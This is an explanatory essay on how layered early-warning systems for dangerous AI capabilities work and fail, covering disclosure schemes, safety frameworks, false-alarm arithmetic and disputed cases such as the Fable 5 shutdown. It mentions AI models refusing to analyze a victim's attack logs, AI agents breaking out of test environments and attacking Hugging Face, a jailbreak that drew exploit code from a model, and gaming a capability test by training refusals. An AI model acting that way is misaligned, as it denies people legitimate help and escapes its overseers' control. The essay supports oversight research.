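# How layered early-warning systems for AI fail: false alarms, gaming, capture and delayed response

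## How a layered early-warning system for AI works

An early-warning system for artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the people, tests, rules and channels that detect a danger from an AI model in time and bring about a response. Most of the dangers come from a model's ability to break into computer networks, help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or act outside human control. Such abilities can appear without anyone intending them, and developers may learn of them only by testing. Governments and companies have therefore built several layers, each able to catch a danger on its own. They include the developer's own tests, outside evaluators, legal duties to report, and contacts between governments. As of late 2026, each of these exists somewhere, but the links between them are much weaker than the layers themselves.

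### From testing to warning

The idea grew out of model evaluation. In 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities before release, so that a bad result could serve as an early warning.

A test result warns only the people who see it, though. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (June 2024), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and colleagues found four gaps in how dangerous AI capabilities were identified, reported and handled. Evaluations were immature, and experts did not agree on which capabilities were dangerous. People who found such capabilities had reasons not to tell the government. The government office that received reports had no good way of using them, and for several risks no agency was clearly responsible for the response. They proposed a remedy based on cybersecurity, where a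 researcher who finds a software flaw often tells the maker privately first, so that the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it.

Jam Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee condensed the scheme into a memo for Congress, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in 2024. The memo describes three roles. Finders, who may be company staff, government testers, contractors or independent researchers, identify an AI capability that could pose a threat. A coordinator collects their reports, ranks them and passes them on to defenders, the agencies and companies that can reduce the threat or use the capability for protection. The memo distinguishes this system from incident reporting, which starts after something has gone wrong.

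The memo proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, act as coordinator. The bureau would need about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. It was a natural choice in 2024 because an executive order from President Biden already required developers to report to it. The memo warned that the next administration might overturn that order, and President Trump rescinded it on his first day in office.

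### One warning from test to action

Suppose an American developer has trained a new model but not yet released it. The case and its numbers are invented, but the sequence of events follows an example in the memo. The company's evaluation team tests the model on forty simulated business networks. It breaks into twenty-three of them without human help, whereas the previous model broke into six. That count is a signal, an observation that may indicate danger. The testers know how many attempts each break-in took, how closely the simulations resemble real networks and how hard they tried to draw out the model's full ability. They can repeat the test and tell their superiors, but at this company they cannot stop the release.

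The developer's published policy sets the threshold, the level at which a signal counts as a warning, at half of the networks, and twenty-three is over it. The policy also contains a trigger, a rule that requires a stated action when a threshold is crossed. In this case, the developer can't release the model until engineers have added safeguards and senior executives have approved them. The executives have read a two-page summary of the test, and they know the launch date and roughly what their competitors are about to ship. They can follow the trigger, offer the model to only a few customers, or decide that testing on networks without human guards overstates the danger and that the model has not really crossed the threshold.

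The company's lawyers and policy staff then decide whom to tell and how much. Under the memo's plan, they would send the coordinator a full account of the tests, the safeguards and the computing power used for the model. But in late 2026, they are largely free to decide for themselves. Pranav Mehta points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) that neither the export-control bureau nor the government's AI testing center has a mandate to demand such reports.

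If the report goes out, the coordinator's staff can compare it with reports from other developers, which nobody inside the company can see. A second company may have reported a similar jump three weeks earlier, for example. The staff can ask for more detail, rank the report against the others and choose who receives it. O'Brien and colleagues wanted an agreed scale for the ranking, modeled on the one the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses to decide which software flaws need attention first. Without such a scale, the ranking depends on the judgment of whoever is on duty.

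Here the report goes to CISA, which would lead on AI threats to critical infrastructure under the memo's plan. A nuclear finding would go to the Department of Energy. CISA's engineers know which utilities and hospitals run old software, but they have never used the model. They verify that it can find certain flaws in some older systems, then contract with the developer and the operators to have the model search for those flaws so the operators can patch them. Meanwhile, the developer restricts access to the model. If the threat had endangered hundreds or thousands of lives, officials following the memo's plan would have escalated it to the President and the National Security Council.

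The testers understand the model best but have the least power to make decisions, and the officials who can mobilize a response work from a summary of a summary. The system makes people safer only at the last step, when a response happens, and that step depends on every handover before it.

### The layers in late 2026

The developer's policy in this example is a frontier safety framework, a published statement of which capabilities require which safeguards. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, indexes these documents in *Published company policies*. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what they share, including tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, some internal and external oversight, and a procedure for revising the policy. The frameworks differ on thresholds. Those of xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of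 the others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, centers on published Risk Reports. According to Anthropic's change log, an April revision gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request an outside review of those reports and to approve the reviewers.

Companies write these frameworks themselves and can rewrite them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of them and found the commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had met them. Companies could fix much of the weakness by copying one another, since a company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the current median.

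Outside evaluators form another layer. Besides METR, they include government bodies, the best established of which is the UK AI Security Institute. It has published research on more than 30 frontier systems, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report by a largely Chinese group of experts. The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do, including what its safeguards would normally block. Experts from other agencies take part through a task force, which is about the closest thing the United States has to a working link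 between finders and defenders.

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar agreements. All the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted. By November, CAISI had a new name based on "super intelligence", the President's preferred term for AI. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its findings, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's and slightly more than the 2024 memo proposed for the coordinator's office alone.

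On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI security that created a separate federal process. National security officials are to build a classified test of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed the threshold, and the government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before any other partner receives the model. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, and that no outsider is in a position to catch mistakes. The administration finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but still had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers outside the classified process therefore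 cannot tell whether a model that succeeds in 23 of 40 break-in attempts would exceed the threshold.

This route is also voluntary. The order expressly grants no power to require licenses or clearance for new models. A bill that two members of Congress introduced in November would make NSA review compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, although a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. In September six companies signed a White House accord with four layers: internal controls, a separate internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* noted that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

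Most binding duties come from elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them adversarially and report serious incidents. In the United States, individual states have gone further than Congress. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. New York has also started its own testing program, but it can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. A presidential task force was still discussing national standards for incident reports on November 12, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A duty to report incidents also may not cover the invented warning, because nothing has gone wrong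 yet.

Reporting is also limited in most other places. The World Internet Conference report assessed 24 countries and found that only about a quarter had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not).

Contacts between governments are the newest layer. Government evaluators from several countries have jointly tested AI agents through a shared network. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported that Bessent did not explain how it would work. Five days later the White House announced that the two countries had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel,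 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. If he is right, the international layer cannot work until domestic reporting does, and Washington is still discussing domestic reporting.

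### Mehta's two-layer proposal

In July 2026 Mehta, of MATS Research in Berkeley, published the most detailed design so far for connecting these pieces, the Macro-Prudential Early Warning and Response System (MEWRS). The term "macro-prudential" comes from banking. After the 2008 crisis, regulators began to watch for risks building up across all banks at once, as well as checking whether each bank was sound. Mehta argues that AI oversight is still at the earlier stage, with each test or framework covering only one model or company. The proposal applies to the systems that developers run internally, which are often their most capable and which few rules cover.

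Layer A extends the finder-coordinator-defender model. Finders file structured reports on dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy or loss of control, security breaches such as model theft, and alignment failures such as hidden backdoors. A government coordinator ranks each report by how far the damage could spread, whether anyone has confirmed it, and whether similar signals have come from other developers. If one technique defeats safeguards on systems at two companies within the same period, that counts as a separate signal. The report then goes to one of four standing working groups, which cover cyber threats, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group has agreed in advance on its first moves, such as cutting a system off from the network or revoking access. The groups are independent of the companies they hear from, and company staff who serve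 on them step aside when their own employer is involved.

Layer B is modeled on the rule that banks must hold more capital against riskier assets, with safety work and restrictions taking the place of capital. Three metrics measure how much damage a system could do, how thoroughly people have tested it, and how steady its safe behavior is under pressure. A developer whose system scores badly on them must accept tighter network isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment and more independent audits. The requirements follow recent trends and tighten when the whole industry speeds up. Controls can also tighten at once if a model crosses a danger threshold declared in advance. In the invented case, the twenty-three break-ins would lead to restrictions on the developer's internal use of the model as well as a report.

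None of this exists yet. Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot that legislation could later build on, and the paper reports no experiments. Mehta also concedes that the banking comparison fails in two ways, because nobody can audit capability as they would a balance sheet, and no central bank can rescue the system if the safeguards fail.

Mehta names seven ways the scheme could fail. Industry could capture the regulator. The state could abuse the coordinator's powers, for surveillance or to punish companies out of political favor. The cost of compliance could entrench the largest developers. Countries that stay out could become havens. Strict rules could slow useful research or drive work underground. Companies could race toward a milestone, or hide their progress, before stricter requirements take hold. They could also game the metrics, which Mehta considers the most structurally important failure.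 The list omits false alarms and alarm fatigue, the tendency of people who receive many alarms, most of them false, to respond more slowly or not at all. This omission is surprising because the design sends so many kinds of report through one coordinator. O'Brien and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that companies anxious about liability might report too much and swamp the people reading the reports.

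### How a warning can go wrong

Any single judgment in such a system has four possible outcomes.

| | The danger is real | The danger is absent |
|---|---|---|
| **A warning goes out** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **No warning goes out** | Miss | Correct silence |

The developer's report of twenty-three break-ins could be a correct warning or a false alarm. It is correct if the model can do the same to real networks. If the simulations were much easier than real networks, it is a false alarm, and CISA's engineers have spent weeks on it. If the company had set its threshold at thirty networks, the same model would have passed without a report. That silence could have been correct or a miss, and outsiders could not have told which until someone was harmed. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better test, or a second layer that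 tests the model in a different way. The second layer helps much less if it repeats the first one's mistake. If the company, CAISI and the British institute all rely on the same forty simulations, one flaw in them would mislead all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

The table applies when everyone along the chain is trying to get the answer right, but the developer in the example has an obvious interest in a low score. It could train the model to refuse the kind of task in the test, so that the count drops to nineteen while the skill remains available to anyone who words the request differently. This is gaming, which means improving a measured value without reducing the risk it is meant to measure. The company could also leave the score unchanged and keep it private. The 2024 memo gives ordinary reasons for withholding, such as fear of leaking trade secrets or inviting regulatory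 liability, and a company can have these reasons without believing that it is hiding a danger.

Capture happens when overseers bend their judgment or rules to suit the interests of those they oversee, and it doesn't require a bribe. For example, an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for access has reason to word its findings gently. CAISI's staff have recently been reporting informally to the White House, and critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials might soften or bury its findings in deference to the industry.

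A warning can also be true, complete and honestly handled but arrive too late. After an OpenAI agent attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and other developers disclosed further cases of agents breaking out of their test environments. CNA reported that these disclosures often came weeks or months after the breakouts, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found out about them.

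## False alarms, missed warnings and alarm fatigue

If the hypothetical developer lowered its threshold from half of the simulated networks to a quarter, it would miss fewer dangerous models but stop more harmless ones, because some models of both kinds score between the two thresholds.

Anthropic openly made this trade-off with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026 with strong protections against misuse for hacking. Small AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation and block requests that look like cyberattacks. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company explains that it deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin would stop more real attacks but also block more programmers with ordinary questions.

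How far to go in that direction depends on how rare the danger is and on what each kind of mistake costs.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 model in 100 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Someone who hears those figures might expect the alarms to be right about nine times in ten. But of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 are safe, and the test flags 495 of those. That makes 585 alarms, of which only 90, or about 15%, are true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

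P(dangerous | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

Safe models outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all models that are dangerous. Two thirds of the alarms would be true if 1 model in 10 were dangerous, but fewer than 2% would be if it were 1 in 1,000.

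Any base rate for dangerous AI models is a guess, because developers have built few frontier models and the share that are dangerous presumably rises as models improve. Two experts can therefore accept the same test result but disagree about whether the alarm is false if they assume different base rates.

### When a doubtful alarm deserves a response

A 15% chance of danger can be plenty. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C_false the cost of responding when it is absent, and C_miss the harm that a response would have prevented. Responding wastes (1 − p) × C_false on average, and doing nothing loses p × C_miss. A response is worthwhile when

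p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/51, or about 2%. The developer in the example should then respond to every alarm, since a flagged model has a 15% chance of being dangerous. It can leave the unflagged models alone, because only about 0.1% of them are dangerous.

A model with a 2% to 50% probability of being dangerous is more likely safe than not, but the rule still calls for a response. So a well-set system will produce mostly false alarms, unless dangerous models are common or the test separates them from safe ones almost perfectly. An official who acted only on alarms that were probably true would ignore a one-in-three chance of disaster.

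The table compares the test in the example with two other settings of the same test, also invented. It covers 10,000 models, and each false alarm counts as a loss of 1.

| Threshold | Dangerous models caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Total cost if a miss costs 50 | Total cost if a miss costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 99 | 41% | 1,599 | 15,099 |
| Middle | 90 | 495 | 15% | 995 | 5,495 |
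| Low | 99 | 1,980 | 5% | 2,030 | 2,480 |

If a miss costs 50 false alarms, the middle threshold is cheapest. If it costs 500, the low threshold is cheapest even though 95% of its alarms are false. A high share of false alarms is therefore no proof that somebody set the threshold badly. (A company's own threshold may differ from the public's, for instance when it fears a fine for failing to report.)

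The rule assumes that people respond to the 585th alarm as they did to the first, which is doubtful. If people learn from false alarms to stop listening, each one also makes them more likely to ignore the next real warning. C_false should include that added risk, which raises the right threshold. Researchers have tried to measure this effect mainly in hospitals and among people who live in tornado-prone areas.

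### What repeated false alarms do to people

Monitors in intensive care sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen crosses a set limit. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that studies have found 86% to 99.5% of these alarms are false, and nurses respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that responding takes up 35% of a nurse's working time. American regulators have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue.

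*Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports a less extreme figure, with fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms being actionable, meaning that staff should intervene within a set time to stop the patient getting worse. The figure is low partly because this definition excludes accurate alarms that need no response, such as those for a real irregular heartbeat that needs no treatment. A nurse who responds to one of these loses as much time as with a false alarm from a loose sensor.

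Hospitals can check whether an alarm was false by reviewing recorded monitor signals. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored every monitor signal from 461 intensive-care patients. Trained nurses then classified 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms under a fixed protocol. People who disagree about an AI alarm rarely have a comparable recording.

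Evidence on how nurses respond to alarms is more limited. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports nurses' responses before and after the introduction of a manual on handling alarms. Before the manual, nurses responded ineffectively to 61.1% of alarms, meaning that they silenced them, reacted late, ignored them or switched them off without looking for the cause. Afterwards the figure was 53.06%.

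Most alarms still went without a proper response after the nurses had help, but the study can't show how much of this was due to fatigue. Most of the alarms sounded in the morning, when nurses were also busy with procedures, doctors' rounds and visitors. Nurses may also have had good reason to ignore some alarms, since an experienced nurse can often guess which ones come from a loose sensor. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that the exact relation between the number of alarms and the degree of fatigue is unknown, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure fatigue.

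Tornado warnings allow a closer test because their false-alarm rate varies from place to place. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). Each false alarm also takes up people's time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that when forecasters warned whole counties at once, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings, worth $2.7 billion.

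In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed), holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more. False alarms and longer warning times had effects of about the same size, so they concluded that forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or the reverse. If they are right, alarm fatigue would have offset any lives saved by a lower warning threshold.

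But they counted casualties and did not observe what people did when the sirens sounded. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people what they had done. They telephoned households in counties affected by 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010, within a few weeks of each event, and completed 804 interviews. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. Based on the study's coefficients, the odds of acting were about 18% lower when the false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher.

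Surprisingly, nearly 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict what its residents believed, and their beliefs did not predict whether they took shelter. These results are hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that people notice false alarms and lose faith in warnings. People may learn from experience without being able to report it, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that also makes people slower to act.

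There are other reasons to be careful with this finding, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution. Only 11% of the sampled numbers led to a completed interview, and women and people over 65 were overrepresented. Much of the earlier research they review, on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes, found no such effect. They also cite work by Ripberger and colleagues that linked trust in the National Weather Service to both missed tornadoes and false alarms. A forecaster who raises the warning threshold to protect the service's credibility may therefore damage it by missing more tornadoes.

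American forecasters have since raised their threshold for tornado warnings anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that their skill is unchanged, but with the higher threshold they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons told the paper that reducing false alarms had merit.

How much of this applies to AI depends on who receives the alarms. According to the 2024 memo for Congress, the coordinator would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year. That is at most about four per working day, far fewer than the alarms a nurse gets from a single patient. A company employee who reads automated alerts about thousands of AI agents is closer to the nurse's situation. For the coordinator, tornado warnings are probably a better comparison, and the evidence from them suggests an effect that is plausible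 but of uncertain size.

That effect would have to be very large to change the worked example's conclusion. If fatigue made each false alarm five times as harmful, the cutoff for responding would rise from 2% to about 9%, still below the 15% chance that an alarm is true.

### The search for false alarms in regulation

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner for the European Environment Agency, found almost no false alarms in the history of health and environmental regulation. This is evidence against the claim that most alarms are false. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and then checked each case against the scientific reviews.

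Four cases still counted as false alarms. In 1971 US officials had farmers plant extra corn because they feared a blight, which came back much weaker than expected. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu. In 1977 it required a cancer warning on saccharin, an artificial sweetener. And for many years the Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow food irradiation.

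Of the other 84 cases on the list, 28 were real risks, including acid rain and second-hand smoke, and 32 were still scientifically unresolved. In 11 cases, no government had ever acted. In 7, the critics had looked at only one of several risks, and in 6, the real issue was that action against one danger might create another.

This result depends largely on the definition of a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if a government had imposed a measure and later science gave "high confidence", at least 67%, that the suspected risk was absent. This excluded the 32 unresolved cases, although nobody had shown that they were dangerous either. If all of them proved harmless, the number of false alarms could rise from 4 to as many as 36 of the 88 cases.

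The definition also excludes alarms that no government acted on. The supposed link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella was a false alarm in the ordinary sense. Large studies found no association, and British vaccination rates fell while parents worried. Hansen and Tickner exclude the case because health agencies never restricted the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of excessive regulation, but a study of alarm fatigue should count the case because parents still heard the alarm.

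The figure of 4 out of 88 is also not a false-alarm rate. Most of the cases came from a handful of books critical of regulation, so the list is a sample of complaints and leaves out most of the warnings that governments have acted on. The review's claim that false alarms are rare compared with misses has a similar weakness, because the agency's first volume of case studies contained only misses. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

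The finding is still compatible with the arithmetic of base rates. A heart monitor sounds at the first odd reading, whereas a regulation usually comes after years of studies, hearings and lawsuits. Each of those steps removes false alarms but leaves people exposed to real dangers in the meantime. The review gives several reasons agencies lean toward inaction. An official who acknowledges a danger has to do something about it, the remedy often conflicts with other interests, and the industry may accuse the agency of hysteria. If almost every regulation turns out to have been justified, the threshold for regulating is probably too high.

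The swine flu campaign is the most instructive of the four. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain that resembled the 1918 pandemic virus, and one died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone. The two previous flu pandemics had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. On those figures alone, and assuming vaccines would have prevented the whole loss, the campaign was worth starting if the chance of a pandemic was above 2% or 3%.

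The pandemic never came. After about 40 million people had received the vaccine, officials suspended the campaign because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. Even with hindsight, Hansen and Tickner think the decision was not obviously wrong.

It is unusually clear, though, that this alarm was false. About 160 million Americans were not vaccinated, and the virus appeared nowhere in the world that winter, so the vaccination campaign cannot explain the virus's absence.

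### The disputed AI alarms

It is seldom clear afterwards whether an AI warning was correct. If a safeguard stops an attack, nobody sees the attack, so the outcome looks just like a false alarm. Evidence that the warning was correct has to come from systems the response did not affect, such as the same model without its safeguards or an unrestricted rival model.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which combines stronger security against theft with classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed this protection, but Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, and the company could no longer rule out the danger. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said in TIME's *New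 Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it could not rule out a dangerous biological capability in one of its models.

Later tests could show that these were false alarms. The classifiers are separate from the model, so researchers can switch them off and measure whether the model alone helps novices plan dangerous work better than they could on their own. If it doesn't, the model lacked the feared capability. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it reached that conclusion. Such a trial could not show whether anyone would have misused the capability, because the classifiers were blocking the people who might have tried.

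Even a clear negative result would not make the precaution a mistake. Both companies had judged the probability of danger too high to ignore, though neither had announced that its model was dangerous. Under the threshold rule, a probability of a few percent is enough to justify a response when the harm could be mass death and the response requires some extra computing and wrongly blocks a few questions.

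The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was more disruptive, because most customers could not use the model at all. Anthropic said the model was a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. It gave access to selected organizations, at first including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model. Skeptics suspected that Anthropic's claim was hype. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, noted that the UK AI Security Institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, although the institute had called it a step up over earlier models.

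In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence as of June and split the alarm into two claims. The evidence supported the first, which concerned exploits, meaning working attacks on a known flaw. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics had thought the two models equal because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos, which was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received.

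The other claim, about finding flaws, is harder to judge. At 21 notable organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had already checked it with other AI scanners. Mythos then found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

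Researchers could settle this without waiting for a disaster by giving Mythos and an older model the same code and budget, then counting the real flaws each found. If the counts were close, half of the April warning would have been a false alarm. Epoch AI leaves the question open, partly because no existing benchmark of flaw-finding is hard enough to distinguish between the best models.

The order that took Fable 5 offline is the strongest candidate for a false alarm. On June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter contained no specific reasons,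 and officials had given only an oral description of a narrow jailbreak, a way of using prompts to get around the model's safeguards.

The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon. They had persuaded Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

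If those results hold, the jailbreak was real but not dangerous, like the irregular heartbeat that needs no treatment. The evidence comes from the company the order hurt, but the comparison models were available to others, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

The outcome doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government's testing center, CAISI, examined it. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after the company agreed to security commitments. Officials can cite the new classifier as proof that something was broken, and Anthropic can respond by pointing to Haiku. In AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a group that had helped draft an open letter against the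 order asked for a more grounded and transparent process. Publishing the government's evidence would be a good start, because outsiders could then check whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything that weaker models did not.

Anthropic also objected that, by this standard, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. The argument is self-serving but sound, since a test that flags every model, safe or dangerous, doesn't change the probability that a given model is dangerous.

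The shutdown lasted 18 days, and Anthropic says the new classifier blocks more harmless requests in routine coding. Such false alarms can also hinder the victim of an attack when it needs help. When AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face in July, the company asked Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model to analyze the attack logs. Both refused because the logs contained real attack commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model without such restrictions. The new classifier can't fully explain the refusals, since the older model refused too.

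### Graded alerts and second tests

The threshold rule gives a different cutoff for each response. If extra testing costs a fiftieth as much as a miss, it is worthwhile at a probability of about 2%. Taking a widely used model off the market might cost half as much as a miss, which would require a probability above 33%. A system with several alert levels can match the response to the evidence, whereas the June order started with the most expensive response.

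Sorting alarms by priority helps less if every priority level makes a noise. Monitors in the neonatal unit described in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* already sorted their blood-oxygen alarms this way. Only 6% were red, and the rest were yellow. About two thirds of the yellow alarms resolved on their own, and staff silenced the others. Nurses could tell from the color which alarms were urgent, but the yellow ones still interrupted them. A coordinator who received every minor jailbreak as a formal warning would have the same problem.

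Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attack requires, and how easily others could learn the technique. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic has also made its false alarms less disruptive. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This lowers C_false, which justifies a lower threshold, so the system can catch more attacks for the same total loss.

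A second test can reduce false alarms. Suppose the developer in the example retests its 585 flagged models with an equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first test's. About 25 of the 495 safe models and 81 of the 90 dangerous ones would fail again. The share of alarms that are true would rise from 15% to 77%, giving the people who receive them much better reason to take them seriously.

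But the second test clears nine dangerous models, so misses rise from 10 to 19. If a miss does as much harm as 50 false alarms, the total harm, measured in false alarms, falls only from 995 to about 975, without counting the extra testing. If a miss does as much harm as 500, the total rises from 5,495 to about 9,500. A second test of the same quality therefore improves the credibility of alarms more than it improves safety.

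Checking that a warning persists before sounding an alarm delays the response, and how much that matters depends on the danger. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. A monitor that waited 30 seconds before sounding would have avoided most of these alarms, but it would also have delayed the alarm for a baby in real trouble by 30 seconds.

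Delay would have done far more harm in 1976. A member of the government's vaccine advisory committee suggested making the swine flu vaccine and storing it until a clearer signal appeared. According to Hansen and Tickner, the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues rejected the idea because people would fall ill and perhaps die before the vaccine reached them. They were thinking of the 1957 pandemic, when only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before the massive outbreaks began.

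The usual way around the delay is to take a light, reversible precaution at the first alarm and run the second test while it is in force. Anthropic did roughly this with Opus 4. It works only if somebody runs the test and is willing to lift the precaution afterwards. With Fable 5, the precaution was burdensome and the review took more than two weeks, although a first check needed very little time. On the day the order arrived, Anthropic reported that other public models could find the same flaws.

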